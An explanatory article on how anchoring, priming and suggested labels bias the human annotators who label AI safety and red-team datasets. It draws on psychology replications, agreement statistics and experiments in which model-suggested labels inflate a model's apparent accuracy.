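# Anchoring and priming of annotators in AI evaluation and red-team data

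## Safety labels and the cues annotators see

Anchoring and priming are two ways that something a person has just seen can change their next judgement. In AI safety, that judgement is often a label. A paid annotator reads a language model's output and marks it harmful or not harmful, and researchers use datasets of thousands of these labels to test models and train new ones. The annotator usually sees the text alongside instructions, a heading, and perhaps an answer that another model has proposed, and any of these can change the label they give the same text.

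### Making a labelled dataset

An item may be a lone prompt, a prompt with the model's reply, or a whole conversation. Several annotators (also called raters) judge each item separately, and the people building the dataset combine their answers into one label. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical operation at Nvidia. Twelve annotators gave 86,736 answers, at least three for each item. They could choose "Safe", one or more hazard categories such as "Threat", or "Needs Caution" for cases they could not settle. A majority vote then decided whether each item was labeled safe or unsafe.

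Ghosh and colleagues counted "Needs Caution" as safe when they trained their models, though a more defensive developer could count it as unsafe. Their annotators had also judged the prompt and reply as one unit, so a polite refusal could be labeled unsafe because of the request it turned down. The team therefore had three language models vote on whether the reply by itself was unsafe.

Rating scales and the number of annotators vary between datasets. Annotators for *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) scored items 0 for safe, 0.5 for potentially harmful and 1 for harmful, so a team can average the scores instead of counting votes. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues asked more than a hundred raters about each of 350 conversations, with "No", "Yes" and "Unsure" as the possible answers, but they note that most annotation tasks use three to five raters. *On the Safety of Conversational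 Models* (2021) used three crowdworkers per item and took the answer chosen by at least two of them as the label. With so few votes, a cue that changes one person's answer can reverse a two-to-one majority.

### Red-team data and their uses

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to see whether it will misbehave. Red-team data are the records of those attempts, together with labels for harm or success. Aroyo and colleagues took their conversations from a corpus of about 8,000, in which people were told to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable or unsafe answer. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators of red-team data judge whether an output is harmful, how severe the harm is, and whether safety measures work.

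The best-known measure calculated from these labels is the attack success rate, the proportion of attempts that an evaluator judges successful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found it in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed. If an evaluator judges 40 of 1,000 attempts successful, the rate is 4 per cent. If a cue leads the evaluator to count another 20 borderline replies as successes, the rate rises to 6 per cent.

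Developers also train classifiers on safety labels, including the "guard" models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Crowdworkers for *BeaverTails* (2023) labelled question-answer pairs for harm, 333,963 of them in the larger release, and then ranked replies to the same prompt by helpfulness and by harmlessness. Developers can use such rankings to train a reward model, which scores replies so that another model can learn to write higher-scoring ones.

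Human labels are also used to check automated judges, which are models that label other models' outputs. Of the 76 papers in the review by Wan and colleagues, only 13 used human annotation to evaluate attacks, while 35 used a language model as judge and 39 used a specified classifier (many combined several methods). But *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide whose authors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, recommends comparing an automated judge with human labels before relying on it, and using several raters when the property is subjective, as harmfulness is. A team can therefore use a small sample of human labels to decide whether to trust a judge with a very large number of outputs. If the same cue has biased both the human labels and the judge in the same direction, the judge will look more accurate than it is.

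Anchoring and priming are mainly a problem with borderline replies. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) might see a model answer a request for bomb-making instructions with fictional ones that pose no real risk. Whether the attack succeeded depends on the rule used to judge it. Under the written rule that Wan and colleagues used for their own labels, a reply to a weapons request counts as a success if it gives steps, even ones that would not work, whereas a fake news story counts only if it could plausibly do harm. Another team could defend a different rule, and an annotator without a firm rule has more reason to rely on cues on the screen.

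### An invented screen with five cues

Suppose an attacker asks a chatbot for a text message that pretends to be from a bank. The model replies with two stiff sentences about a locked account, leaves a blank where the link would go, and adds three tips for recognising such messages. A criminal could finish the message in a minute, but the reply would also suit a leaflet for bank customers. The annotator has to choose "Not harmful", "Borderline" or "Harmful", and the screen shows five cues besides the reply.

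| Cue | What the annotator sees | What it could reveal about this reply |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested label | "Model suggestion: Harmful", with that button already selected | Something, if the model is usually right about such replies |
| Attacker's stated aim | "Goal: get bank customers to hand over passwords" | What the attacker would count as success; less about whether the text could do damage |
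| Worked example | In the instructions: "A reply that drafts a fake invoice is Harmful" | Where the requester draws the line; nothing about the reply itself |
| Previous item | A graphic threat against a named person, which the annotator has just marked "Harmful" | Nothing, if the items come in random order |
| Title | "Safety review", across the top of the page | Nothing, beyond a hint about the batch as a whole |

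Real projects contain cues similar to all five. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) has a clear counterpart to the suggested label. A trained annotator labelled 2,123 conversations between people and the companion chatbot Replika, and Ren and colleagues compared the labels with the pooled predictions of 20 language models. Agreement was only moderate, so the annotator reviewed the labels with the predictions as a reference and finalised them. The first labels were blind (given without sight of the cue), and the final ones were cued. Ren and colleagues then graded the same 20 models against the final labels, which makes it hard to tell how much a model's own earlier predictions affected its score. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, also used a suggested label, since its human validators checked whether the hazard category already attached to a prompt was correct.

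A team can also hide such cues from annotators. In the audit for *DANGERLENS* (2026), annotators rated 700 pairs of a prompt and a candidate text without seeing the automated judge's score or the size of the model. Dubois and colleagues advise the same for validating a judge, and add that raters should ideally not know what result the researcher expects.

The attacker's aim is harder to hide from annotators, because a reply often makes no sense without the request. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), annotators read the request and reply together but were instructed to score only the reply's safety. They had to use the request to understand the reply without letting it affect the score, which is hard when the request is vile.

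Instructions normally include worked examples. Ghosh and colleagues gave their annotators "Off-course you want to hurt me!" as an example of "Needs Caution", and told them to consider whether a text made them uncomfortable and what its author intended. Another cue is the previous item, which almost every annotator has seen. Each rater Aroyo and colleagues recruited for their set of 350 conversations rated all of them.

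The closest match to the "Safety review" title is in the annotator guidelines for *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), from an industry consortium. Annotators learned at the outset that their work would help benchmark the safety risks of AI models, and their sheet showed each prompt's interaction type. But the guidelines also tell annotators not to mark a reply unsafe merely because it is not unambiguously safe.

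How to interpret a changed label depends partly on what the cue could reveal about the item. If the model that suggests the label is right about scam messages nine times in ten, an unsure annotator is sensible to follow it, and the cued label may well be better than the blind one. The page title reveals nothing about the reply, so any change it causes is unrelated to what the annotator is judging. The worked example falls between these cases. It carries no evidence about the bank message, but it may show the annotator exactly what the requester means by "harmful", so a changed label could be a corrected mistake.

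### Anchoring, priming and their neighbours

Anchoring pulls a judgement towards a value or answer seen beforehand. On the invented screen, the obvious anchor is the preselected "Harmful" button. The annotator starts from that label and, after reading the reply, adjusts less than the reply warrants. In priming, earlier material changes a judgement by making certain ideas or standards more prominent. The threat in the previous item may leave the annotator thinking about danger, or it may set a standard of severity that makes a clumsy bank message look harmless by comparison. These two kinds of priming would move the label in opposite directions, so showing that the previous item had an effect doesn't explain how it changed the annotator's judgement.

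Researchers use the terms "anchoring" and "priming" in different ways. In *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021) describe anchoring as too much focus on a reference point, and illustrate it with workers who judge which products are relevant to the search "paella pan". After a run of products that have nothing to do with kitchens, an ordinary saucepan looks more relevant than it would after a run of paella pans. On the narrower definition this is priming, because the earlier products change the workers' standard rather than pulling them towards an earlier answer. Psychologists and survey researchers have plenty of experimental evidence on both effects, but their terms do not always match either.

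Three other causes can lead an annotator to choose the same label. Automation bias is deference to a machine because it is a machine, as when an annotator accepts "Harmful" from a model but would have doubted it from a colleague. A demand effect occurs when people answer as the requester seems to want. Under the heading "Safety review", for example, an annotator may label an item harmful because they think the client is paying to have harm found. Draws and colleagues describe a related effect, social desirability, in which workers judge differently because other people may examine their answers.

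Annotators can also keep a preselected label through inattention. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), which compares labelling with answering a survey, notes that survey respondents take mental shortcuts to reduce effort, and will even give incorrect answers to finish faster. Draws and colleagues use the term "satisficing" for doing the minimum a task requires. An annotator who leaves the button on "Harmful" without reading the reply has not considered the suggestion, and would also have left it on "Not harmful".

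Annotators influenced by automation bias and annotators who aren't reading look identical in the finished dataset. The difference still matters in practice, because hiding the model's name might help against automation bias but would do nothing about the failure to read.

### Measuring agreement

Dataset builders usually report how often their annotators gave the same label. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two annotators match. *BeaverTails* has 81.68 per cent agreement on its safe-or-unsafe label. The weakness of this measure is that annotators also match by chance, and do so often when one category is much more common than the other (James, 2026, *Counting on Consensus*).

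Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the case of two annotators. Write Po for the observed agreement and Pe for the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each annotator uses each label. Then

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

In an example with 100 replies, both annotators mark 10 harmful and 80 not harmful, and they split on the other 10, with each calling five of those harmful. They agree on 90, so the observed agreement (Po) is 0.90. Each uses "harmful" 15 per cent of the time. If they labelled independently at those rates, both would choose "harmful" on 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 of the replies and "not harmful" on 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, so the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 0.745. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

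Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. It averages the share of annotator pairs that agree on each item, then corrects for chance agreement using the overall frequency of each category. When three people split two to one on an item, one pair in three agrees. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated when some labels are missing, and on an ordered scale it can count a gap between "safe" and "harmful" as worse than a gap between neighbouring points. For the 100 replies above, alpha is also 0.61.

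Ghosh and colleagues' annotators reached about 74 per cent agreement, and *GuardTrace-VL* reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74, but these figures are on different scales. The kappa is for items on which three experts had at first given three different answers. Those first votes contain no agreement, so the 0.74 presumably describes labels given after the experts had talked.

Annotators can work carefully and still have low agreement. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 on prompts chosen because a strong guard model had misclassified them, and 27.5 per cent of the prompts received a different safe-or-unsafe label from the one in the original dataset. Cues probably influence annotators most on prompts like these.

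A shared cue can also produce high agreement. If the two annotators saw the same suggested label for each of the 10 replies they split on, and accepted it every time, agreement would rise to 100 per cent and kappa to 1, even if the suggestions came from tossing a coin. Kappa's correction for chance assumes that annotators guess independently, but these two would be following the same cue. James makes the general point that agreement establishes reliability, the consistency with which annotators apply a scheme, but not validity, which depends on whether the label captures the property it is meant to measure.

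## What psychology and survey research found

An experiment can show whether a cue influences annotators' answers, which agreement alone cannot. The researcher randomly assigns people to different cues, asks them all the same question and compares their answers. Psychologists have run such experiments on anchoring since the 1970s, mostly using questions with numerical answers. Survey researchers started earlier, with experiments on question wording and order.

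### Measuring an anchor's effect

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent among participants who saw the wheel give 10, and 45 per cent among those who saw it give 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

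Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), devised a way to compare the strength of anchors across questions. Their anchoring index is

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

For the wheel, this gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the medians were as far apart as the anchors.

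Jacowitz and Kahneman also took estimates from a calibration group that saw no anchor, and set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. A labelling team could use blind labels, made without a suggested score, in the same way. Suppose the median blind label for a reply's severity is 45 out of 100. A suggested score of 20 lowers the median to 40, and a suggested score of 80 raises it to 64. The medians differ by 24 points and the suggestions by 60, so the anchoring index is 24/60, or 0.4. Compared with the blind median, the high suggestion moved the labels by 19 points and the low one by only 5. When annotators can only choose "Harmful" or "Not harmful", medians can't be compared this way, and the nearest equivalent is the difference in the share who choose "Harmful" under each suggestion.

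Researchers who study how people take advice usually follow one person through two judgements. They calculate

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement).

Suppose an annotator rates a reply's severity at 40, sees a model's score of 80, and changes the rating to 60. The weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. Ignoring the model would give 0, and adopting its score would give 1. The formula is undefined when the advice matches the initial judgement, so it excludes every item on which the annotator already agreed with the model.

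An average of 0.5 could mean that every annotator moved halfway to the model's answer, or that half of them adopted it and the others ignored it. It is hard to tell which without the individual scores. With a yes-or-no label, nobody can move halfway, so the average is the share of disagreeing annotators who switched. Ren and colleagues' annotator labelled companion-chatbot conversations before seeing any model predictions, which is the right order for this calculation. But the order may itself change the result, because people may be reluctant to give up an answer they have committed to.

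Neither measure shows whether the cue made the judgement worse. If the reply in the example deserved a 60, the advice helped, even though the model's score was 20 points too high.

### Why anchors work

Tversky and Kahneman themselves attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the anchor, move towards a better answer, and stop too soon. They found the same pattern when people produced their own starting point. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median of 2,250, while another saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. On their account, the students multiplied the first few numbers and then extrapolated too little from the result. An annotator could similarly form a view of a long reply from its harmless opening and revise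 that view too little on reaching the dangerous part.

Tversky and Kahneman also apply anchoring to chains of events. If a bag of marbles is 90 per cent red, the probability of drawing a red one seven times in a row, replacing it each time, is 0.48. Yet most people in an experiment they cite preferred to bet on this rather than on an event with a probability of 0.50. They attribute this to people anchoring on the 90 per cent. The same bias could affect safety labels. If a reply gives seven steps, and a novice would get each one right nine times in ten, the whole procedure fails more often than it works. An annotator who anchors on how easy each step looks will overrate the danger.

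*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, found that cognitive load (a demand on attention while people make the estimate) increased anchoring, but incentives had little or no effect. If anchoring happens because people stop adjusting too soon, load should strengthen it and incentives to try harder should weaken it, so the results only partly support that explanation. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* challenges the explanation more directly and reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction from the anchor.

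People may also dislike making large adjustments. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) tested this by using the last digit of participants' mobile phone numbers, an obviously random source, to vary how extreme an adjustment seemed. If the same reluctance affects labelling, an annotator who sees a preselected 5 on a five-point harm scale might move to 4 or 3 when the reply deserves a 1. Small corrections are impossible with a two-option label, so an annotator with mild doubts might keep the preselected option.

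A different explanation is selective retrieval. People judge whether an anchor could be right by looking for evidence that supports it, which is then fresh in their minds when they answer. An annotator who sees "Harmful" next to the bank message would notice the locked account and the space for a link, and pay less attention to the three tips for recognising scams. This explanation predicts that annotators shown different suggestions would highlight different passages, which a team could check by asking them to mark the words that decided their answer. It also predicts that asking annotators for reasons against the suggestion would weaken its effect. More time alone might not, because they could use it to find more support for the same label.

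Anchors might instead change how people use the scale without changing their view of the item. Two annotators could agree that the bank message is a mediocre scam template but score it 60 and 40 because they have different ideas of what 50 means. If so, an anchor should change the scores without changing decisions based on the same opinion. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007), irrelevant anchors had large effects on participants' judgements, but treatment choices did not differ between the low-anchor and high-anchor groups. This doesn't prove that only the use of the scale changed, since a treatment choice may depend on much more than one estimate. But it gives safety teams a reason not to assume that a ten-point shift in severity scores would change which replies the same annotators would want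 blocked.

The format of a question can affect answers in a similar way. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group about 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each, the group gave a low value that they thought the true figure had only a 10 per cent chance of falling below, and a high value that it had only a 10 per cent chance of exceeding. A second group saw the medians of these values and gave the odds that the true figure was above or below each one. If the two groups had been consistent, the second group's median odds would have been 9 to 1, but they were 3 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that the first group adjusted from a best guess, and the second from even odds or from the value in the question. The same annotators may therefore give different results when asked for a probability of harm than when asked to choose a cut-off.

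Finally, people may treat the anchor as a hint. The book chapter *Anchoring effect* describes a judge who has read mixed evidence in a rape case and remembers that the prosecutor demanded 34 months. The judge could reasonably think that the prosecutor knows what sentence such cases usually get, although the chapter uses the case to introduce anchoring as a bias. If people treat anchors as hints, annotators follow a model's suggested label because they think it may be more accurate than their own judgment. The effect should then depend on how informative the source seems, and an obviously random number should have no effect.

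The wheel experiment is evidence against the idea that anchors work only because people take them as hints. But *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that less diagnostic anchors (those less informative about the true answer) had smaller effects, so people do seem to treat the number partly as information. This probably explains more of the effect in labelling, where the suggestion comes from a model chosen for the job. If annotators follow suggestions for this reason, telling them the model's actual error rate should help them decide how far to trust it. It would help less if the suggestion had already drawn their attention to the wrong parts of the reply.

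### Which effects replicated

Other laboratories have repeated many well-known psychology experiments without getting the original result. The first "Many Labs" project, *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Nine of the samples were online, including one of 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site. The project reported effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the higher-scoring group scores above about 62 per cent of the other group when d is 0.3, and above about 98 per cent when d is 2.

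Seven of the effects have some bearing on labelling:

| Effect | What differed between the groups | Size (d) | Share of samples with a significant effect in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical anchoring (four questions) | A number far too high or far too low | 1.17 to 2.42 | 100% |
| "Allow" or "forbid" | The verb in a question about speeches against democracy | 1.96 | 97% |
| Range of answer options | Low or high options for daily hours of television | 0.49 | 67% |
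| Attribution of a quotation | George Washington or Osama bin Laden as the speaker | 0.32 | 47% |
| Question order | Which of two related questions came first | 0.30 | 36% |
| Flag priming | A US flag in two of four photographs | 0.03 | 0% (US samples only) |
| Currency priming | A faint picture of banknotes behind the questions | −0.02 | 3% |

Most samples had roughly a hundred people, too few to detect an effect of 0.3 reliably, so the lower percentages in the middle of the table don't show that those effects exist only in some places. Klein and colleagues found that results depended much more on which effect they were testing than on who took part, and that whether a study ran online or in a laboratory made little systematic difference.

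The anchoring questions were about the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born in the United States each day. Klein and colleagues gave people the anchoring information and then asked for an estimate, without first asking whether the answer was higher or lower than the anchor. Some participants may have taken the number as a fact about the answer, so these large effects do not rule out the explanation that people treat the anchor as a hint.

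The two studies that failed to replicate used cues unrelated to the question. In the flag study, participants estimated what time of day photographs were taken, then gave their views on issues such as abortion and gun control. The original experiment found more conservative answers after photographs with a flag (d = 0.50). In the currency study, the original found that banknotes in the background made people more supportive of the existing social system (d = 0.80). Klein and colleagues also analyzed separately the participants who had done these tasks first, in case the other tasks had interfered, and still found no effect.

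The average anchoring effect is smaller across the whole literature than across the four Many Labs questions. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the average at 0.825 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884) on a scale very close to Cohen's d. The effect stayed large after correction for extensive publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. But individual results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to the size of the effect in any particular labelling task.

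The meta-analysis found reduced or null effects for random numbers, for numbers from a different dimension (such as a length before a question about weight), and for incidental anchors, which are numbers that people see without having to compare them with anything. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated a study of incidental anchoring that tested whether a smartphone's model number influenced estimates of its sales, and found no clear effect in a much larger sample than the original. An item number or a timer in the corner of an annotator's screen is therefore unlikely to cause serious bias, whereas a severity score that the annotator has to confirm or change is much more likely to do so.

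*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, associates incentives with smaller anchoring effects, but the studies it compares also differed in other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* manipulated incentives directly and found that they had little effect on anchoring, so it is better evidence of what a bonus for accuracy would achieve. It also found that a page break between the anchor and the estimate made little difference, so moving a suggested label to the previous screen probably wouldn't protect annotators from it. Debiasing interventions reduced anchoring in both papers.

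Making people accountable for their judgements may not help either, since Brewer and colleagues found that it did not reduce anchoring among doctors. Teams also can't easily screen out the annotators most prone to anchoring. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* pooled data on tests meant to measure this susceptibility as a personal trait, and found that most had very low reliability.

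The evidence supports priming effects from earlier questions on the same subject, the range of answers offered, and the name attached to a text, so an argument about annotators can rely on these. The evidence does not support the idea that a loosely related image or word on the page will change people's judgements by putting them in a certain frame of mind. The "Safety review" title on the invented screen is more like the flag and the banknotes than an anchor. It could still influence labels if annotators read it as a statement of what the client wants, but a researcher would have to test that.

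### Question order and the requester's expectations

Beck (2025) points out in *Improving Annotation Quality* that labelling tasks and surveys both use a standardised procedure to present a person with some material and a fixed set of answers. Survey researchers distinguish two ways an earlier question can change a later answer. Assimilation brings the later answer closer to the earlier one, and contrast pushes it further away.

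The question-order effect in the Many Labs table is a case of assimilation. In a study from 1950, Americans were more willing to let communist reporters work in the United States if they had first answered whether communist countries should admit American reporters. After claiming a freedom for their own side, they found it awkward to refuse it to the other. Klein and colleagues replaced the communist countries with North Korea and found the effect again. A labelling form might produce the same pressure by asking whether a reply contains "specific instructions" before asking whether it is harmful. An annotator who answers yes to the first question may feel committed to answering yes to the second.

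If the graphic threat on the invented screen made the bank message look harmless, that would be a contrast effect. An earlier question can also change how people interpret a later one, or bring particular beliefs to mind. If an earlier question leads half the annotators to rate a reply as more harmful and half to rate it as less harmful by the same amount, the average will not change. A team that looks only at average scores could therefore miss an order effect that altered most of its labels.

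The range of answer options affects what people report because they treat it as information about what is normal. In the television study that Klein and colleagues repeated, some people chose from options that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours" a day. For others, the lowest option was "up to two and a half hours". People who saw the higher range were more likely to report watching more than two and a half hours. On a harm scale with four grades of harmful and one grade of safe, annotators may infer that the requester expects most replies to be harmful to some degree.

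That inference would be a demand effect, and the best direct test of demand effects suggests they are weaker than many researchers feared. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments online with more than 12,000 participants. Telling randomly chosen participants what the researchers expected to find did not change the experimental effects. Even participants who were offered money for answers that fitted the hypothesis did not consistently give them.

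Mummolo and Peterson's result makes it less plausible that annotators routinely guess what a client wants and supply it, but it does not settle the matter for labelling. One reason is that they measured the difference between experimental groups. If a heading led every annotator to mark more replies as harmful, the difference between two groups who both saw the heading could stay the same while the labels in both were too severe. Survey participants also have little to lose by disappointing a political scientist. An annotator whose client can reject the work, or stop sending it, has a stronger reason to find out what the client wants and more chance to learn it from feedback.

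### Dependent verification

The closest precedent for checking a suggested label comes from survey and census offices. When someone describes their job in their own words, a coder assigns it an occupation code, and a second coder may check that code. In dependent verification, the second coder sees the first coder's code and accepts or corrects it. In independent verification, the second coder assigns a code without seeing the first, and a third person may resolve any differences. The US National Center for Health Statistics used dependent verification in a study of mortality coding, which sorts the details of deaths into standard categories.

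Dependent verification is cheaper, but the second coder misses errors that an independent coder would catch. Suppose the first coder miscodes 100 of 1,000 answers. If a dependent verifier accepts half of the wrong codes because they look plausible, and corrects the other 50, the office will record an error rate of 5 per cent for the first coder when the true rate was 10.

Now suppose an independent coder is also wrong 10 per cent of the time and chooses the same wrong code as the first coder on five answers. The two codes will differ on the first coder's other 95 mistakes and on about 90 answers that only the second coder got wrong, which leaves a third person with about 185 cases to resolve. The independent check costs far more but misses five errors instead of 50. Its advantage would shrink on ambiguous answers, where two careful people are more likely to make the same mistake.

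Statisticians recognised the problem long before anyone used language models to label text. Minton (1969) treated inspectors as a further source of error in *Inspection and Correction Error in Data Processing*. Lyberg, Eckman, Roos and Kreuter (2012) later gave four psychological reasons why verifiers accept wrong codes. People try to save mental effort, so they accept a code without examining it thoroughly. They also rely on mental shortcuts, and liking or trusting the source can override their reasoning. Finally, they expect the codes to follow some logic, so they look for a reason why an odd one might be right. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) applied these four principles to suggestions from AI.

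The expectation of logic is close to the hint account of anchoring, and the wish to save effort would produce the same labels as insufficient adjustment. The coding research adds a practical comparison of cued and blind checks by counting the errors that remain after each. Counting errors requires knowing the correct code. A codebook can usually settle whether a school bus driver is in the right category, but it may not settle whether the bank message is harmful. When an annotator keeps a suggested label on a reply like that, nobody can say with confidence that they have missed an error.

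## Suggested labels where several answers are defensible

When several labels are defensible, a model's suggestion can change which one an annotator chooses without anyone making a clear mistake. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how large that change can be.

### Suggestions for five annotators

Schroeder and colleagues used 200 quotations from small-group discussions in New York in 2022, where residents talked about getting help during the Covid-19 pandemic and deciding whether to be vaccinated. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels for these conversations, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" about vaccines, and an annotator could give a quotation any number of them or none. Five crowdworkers labeled each quotation, and most crowdworkers were given 20 quotations. A label became the crowd's answer if at least three of the five chose it.

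A control group labelled without seeing any suggestions. Three other groups saw labels that OpenAI's GPT-4 had chosen from the same list. One group saw them as plain text after the words "Suggested tags:", another saw them after "Suggested tags from AI:", and the third saw them already highlighted in the form. Each annotator took part in only one condition. Schroeder and colleagues then repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and again with GPT-4 on 200 quotations from discussions in Boston, which had 41 possible labels. They report a total of 410 annotators in the preprint but 350 in the abstract of the published version.

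Their main measure is the share of the model's labels for a quotation that the crowd also gave, averaged over all the quotations. If GPT-4 suggests four labels and the crowd chooses two of them, the overlap is 50 per cent. For New York, the results with GPT-4 were:

| Annotators who must choose a label | Overlap without suggestions | Overlap with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
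| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Full consensus was highest, at 38 per cent, in the group with pre-highlighted labels. Llama's suggestions had a somewhat weaker effect, with 65 per cent overlap at the usual three-person threshold.

Majority voting probably enlarged the effect. Suppose five annotators decide independently, and each has a 45 per cent chance of giving a particular label. A majority will give that label 41 per cent of the time. If a suggestion raises each annotator's chance to 70 per cent, a majority will give it 84 per cent of the time, so a 25-point shift in each annotator's chance produces a 43-point shift in the majority's. Real annotators and quotations vary more than this (the calculation predicts far fewer unanimous labels than Schroeder and colleagues observed), but majority voting can still turn a moderate effect on each annotator into a large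 one in the finished dataset.

Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Results for the three displays were within six points of each other at the three-person threshold, and annotators rated the suggestions about equally helpful in all three. This is some evidence against automation bias as the main cause, though people who saw only "Suggested tags" may have guessed that the tags came from AI.

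The suggestions did not save time either. Blind annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on a quotation, compared with 66 seconds for the pre-highlighted group and 78 or 79 for the groups that saw GPT-4's labels as text. The assisted groups also had to answer a question rating the suggestions for each quotation, which may explain the extra time. But the pre-highlighted group would have labeled faster than the blind group only if that one question took more than about 12 seconds.

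Assisted annotators reported understanding the task better and having more confidence in their answers, while their failure rate on two hidden check questions did not change significantly. Schroeder and colleagues had chosen questions whose answers nearly everyone agreed on, so the checks could catch someone who wasn't reading, but not someone who was leaving the hard cases to the model. A team therefore can't rely on its annotators' confidence to show whether they are deferring to the model.

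### Scoring a model against labels it suggested

Developers often summarise how well a model labels text with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's labels that also appear in the reference labels, and recall is the share of the reference labels that the model also gave. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no matches at all.

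Suppose an automated judge marks 200 of 1,000 replies harmful. Blind annotators mark 150, including 90 of the judge's 200. Precision is 90/200, or 0.45, recall is 90/150, or 0.60, and F1 is 0.51. Now suppose the annotators see the judge's labels first. They accept 60 of the 110 replies that only the judge had marked, and drop 30 of the 60 that only they had marked. This gives 180 harmful replies, 150 of which match the judge's, and F1 rises to 0.79 even though the judge's labels have not changed. The proportion of replies that humans call harmful also rises, from 15 to 18 per cent.

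Schroeder and colleagues found an increase of about this size. GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 New York labels was 0.47 against crowd annotators who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 against annotators who had seen its suggestions as plain text. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when they scored it against labels it had suggested.

The increase varied by label, so a team can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. On "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships", a label for the role of community organisations, GPT-4 scored 0.28 against the blind labels and 0.82 against the assisted ones. On "Discussion of post-pandemic future", it scored 0.81 against both. The blind labels showed GPT-4 doing poorly on the first and well on the second, but with the assisted labels it looked equally good at both. A safety team could similarly miss that a judge handles weapons requests well and self-harm badly.

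Suggestions also affect research that counts labels. The blind crowd found only four quotations in which someone based a health decision on data, making this the rarest of the three personal motives on the list. With GPT-4's suggestions shown as plain text, the crowd found 19, the same number as for wanting to get back to normal. The two counts could lead a health department to quite different conclusions about what persuades residents to get vaccinated.

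The exact size of that jump is less certain than its direction. Schroeder and colleagues report an F1 of 0.81, but elsewhere in the paper they give GPT-4's own count for the label as only 12. Comparing 12 labels with 19 can't produce an F1 above 0.77.

### Policy experts and students

Crowdworkers might follow suggestions because they know little about the subject. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) tested four experts in international policy, who analysed long interviews about AI policy in India.

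The experts first listed the topics that came up in the interviews. Two of them worked without seeing GPT-4's suggestions and found 14 and 21 topics, which made 27 after they merged duplicates. The other two started from 22 topics GPT-4 had proposed and ended with a joint list of 12. They mostly grouped or deleted the model's topics and added few of their own.

All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, including five that were missing from GPT-4's list. One was policing and surveillance, which the annotators defended strongly even though it came up in few paragraphs. A safety team that asks a model to propose harm categories could miss rare but serious harms in the same way. Each side had only two experts and read different interviews, so differences between the people or the texts may explain some of the gap between 27 topics and 12.

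The second stage was closer to ordinary labelling. Each expert assigned topics from the final list to the paragraphs of two more interviews, one blind and one with GPT-4's choices highlighted. GPT-4's average precision was 44.0 per cent against the blind labels and 71.4 per cent against the assisted labels, while its average recall was 57.7 and 79.5 per cent. These averages correspond to F1 scores of about 0.50 and 0.75, close to the result with crowdworkers. Average kappa between expert and model rose from 0.44 to 0.72 with suggestions, and it was higher for every interview.

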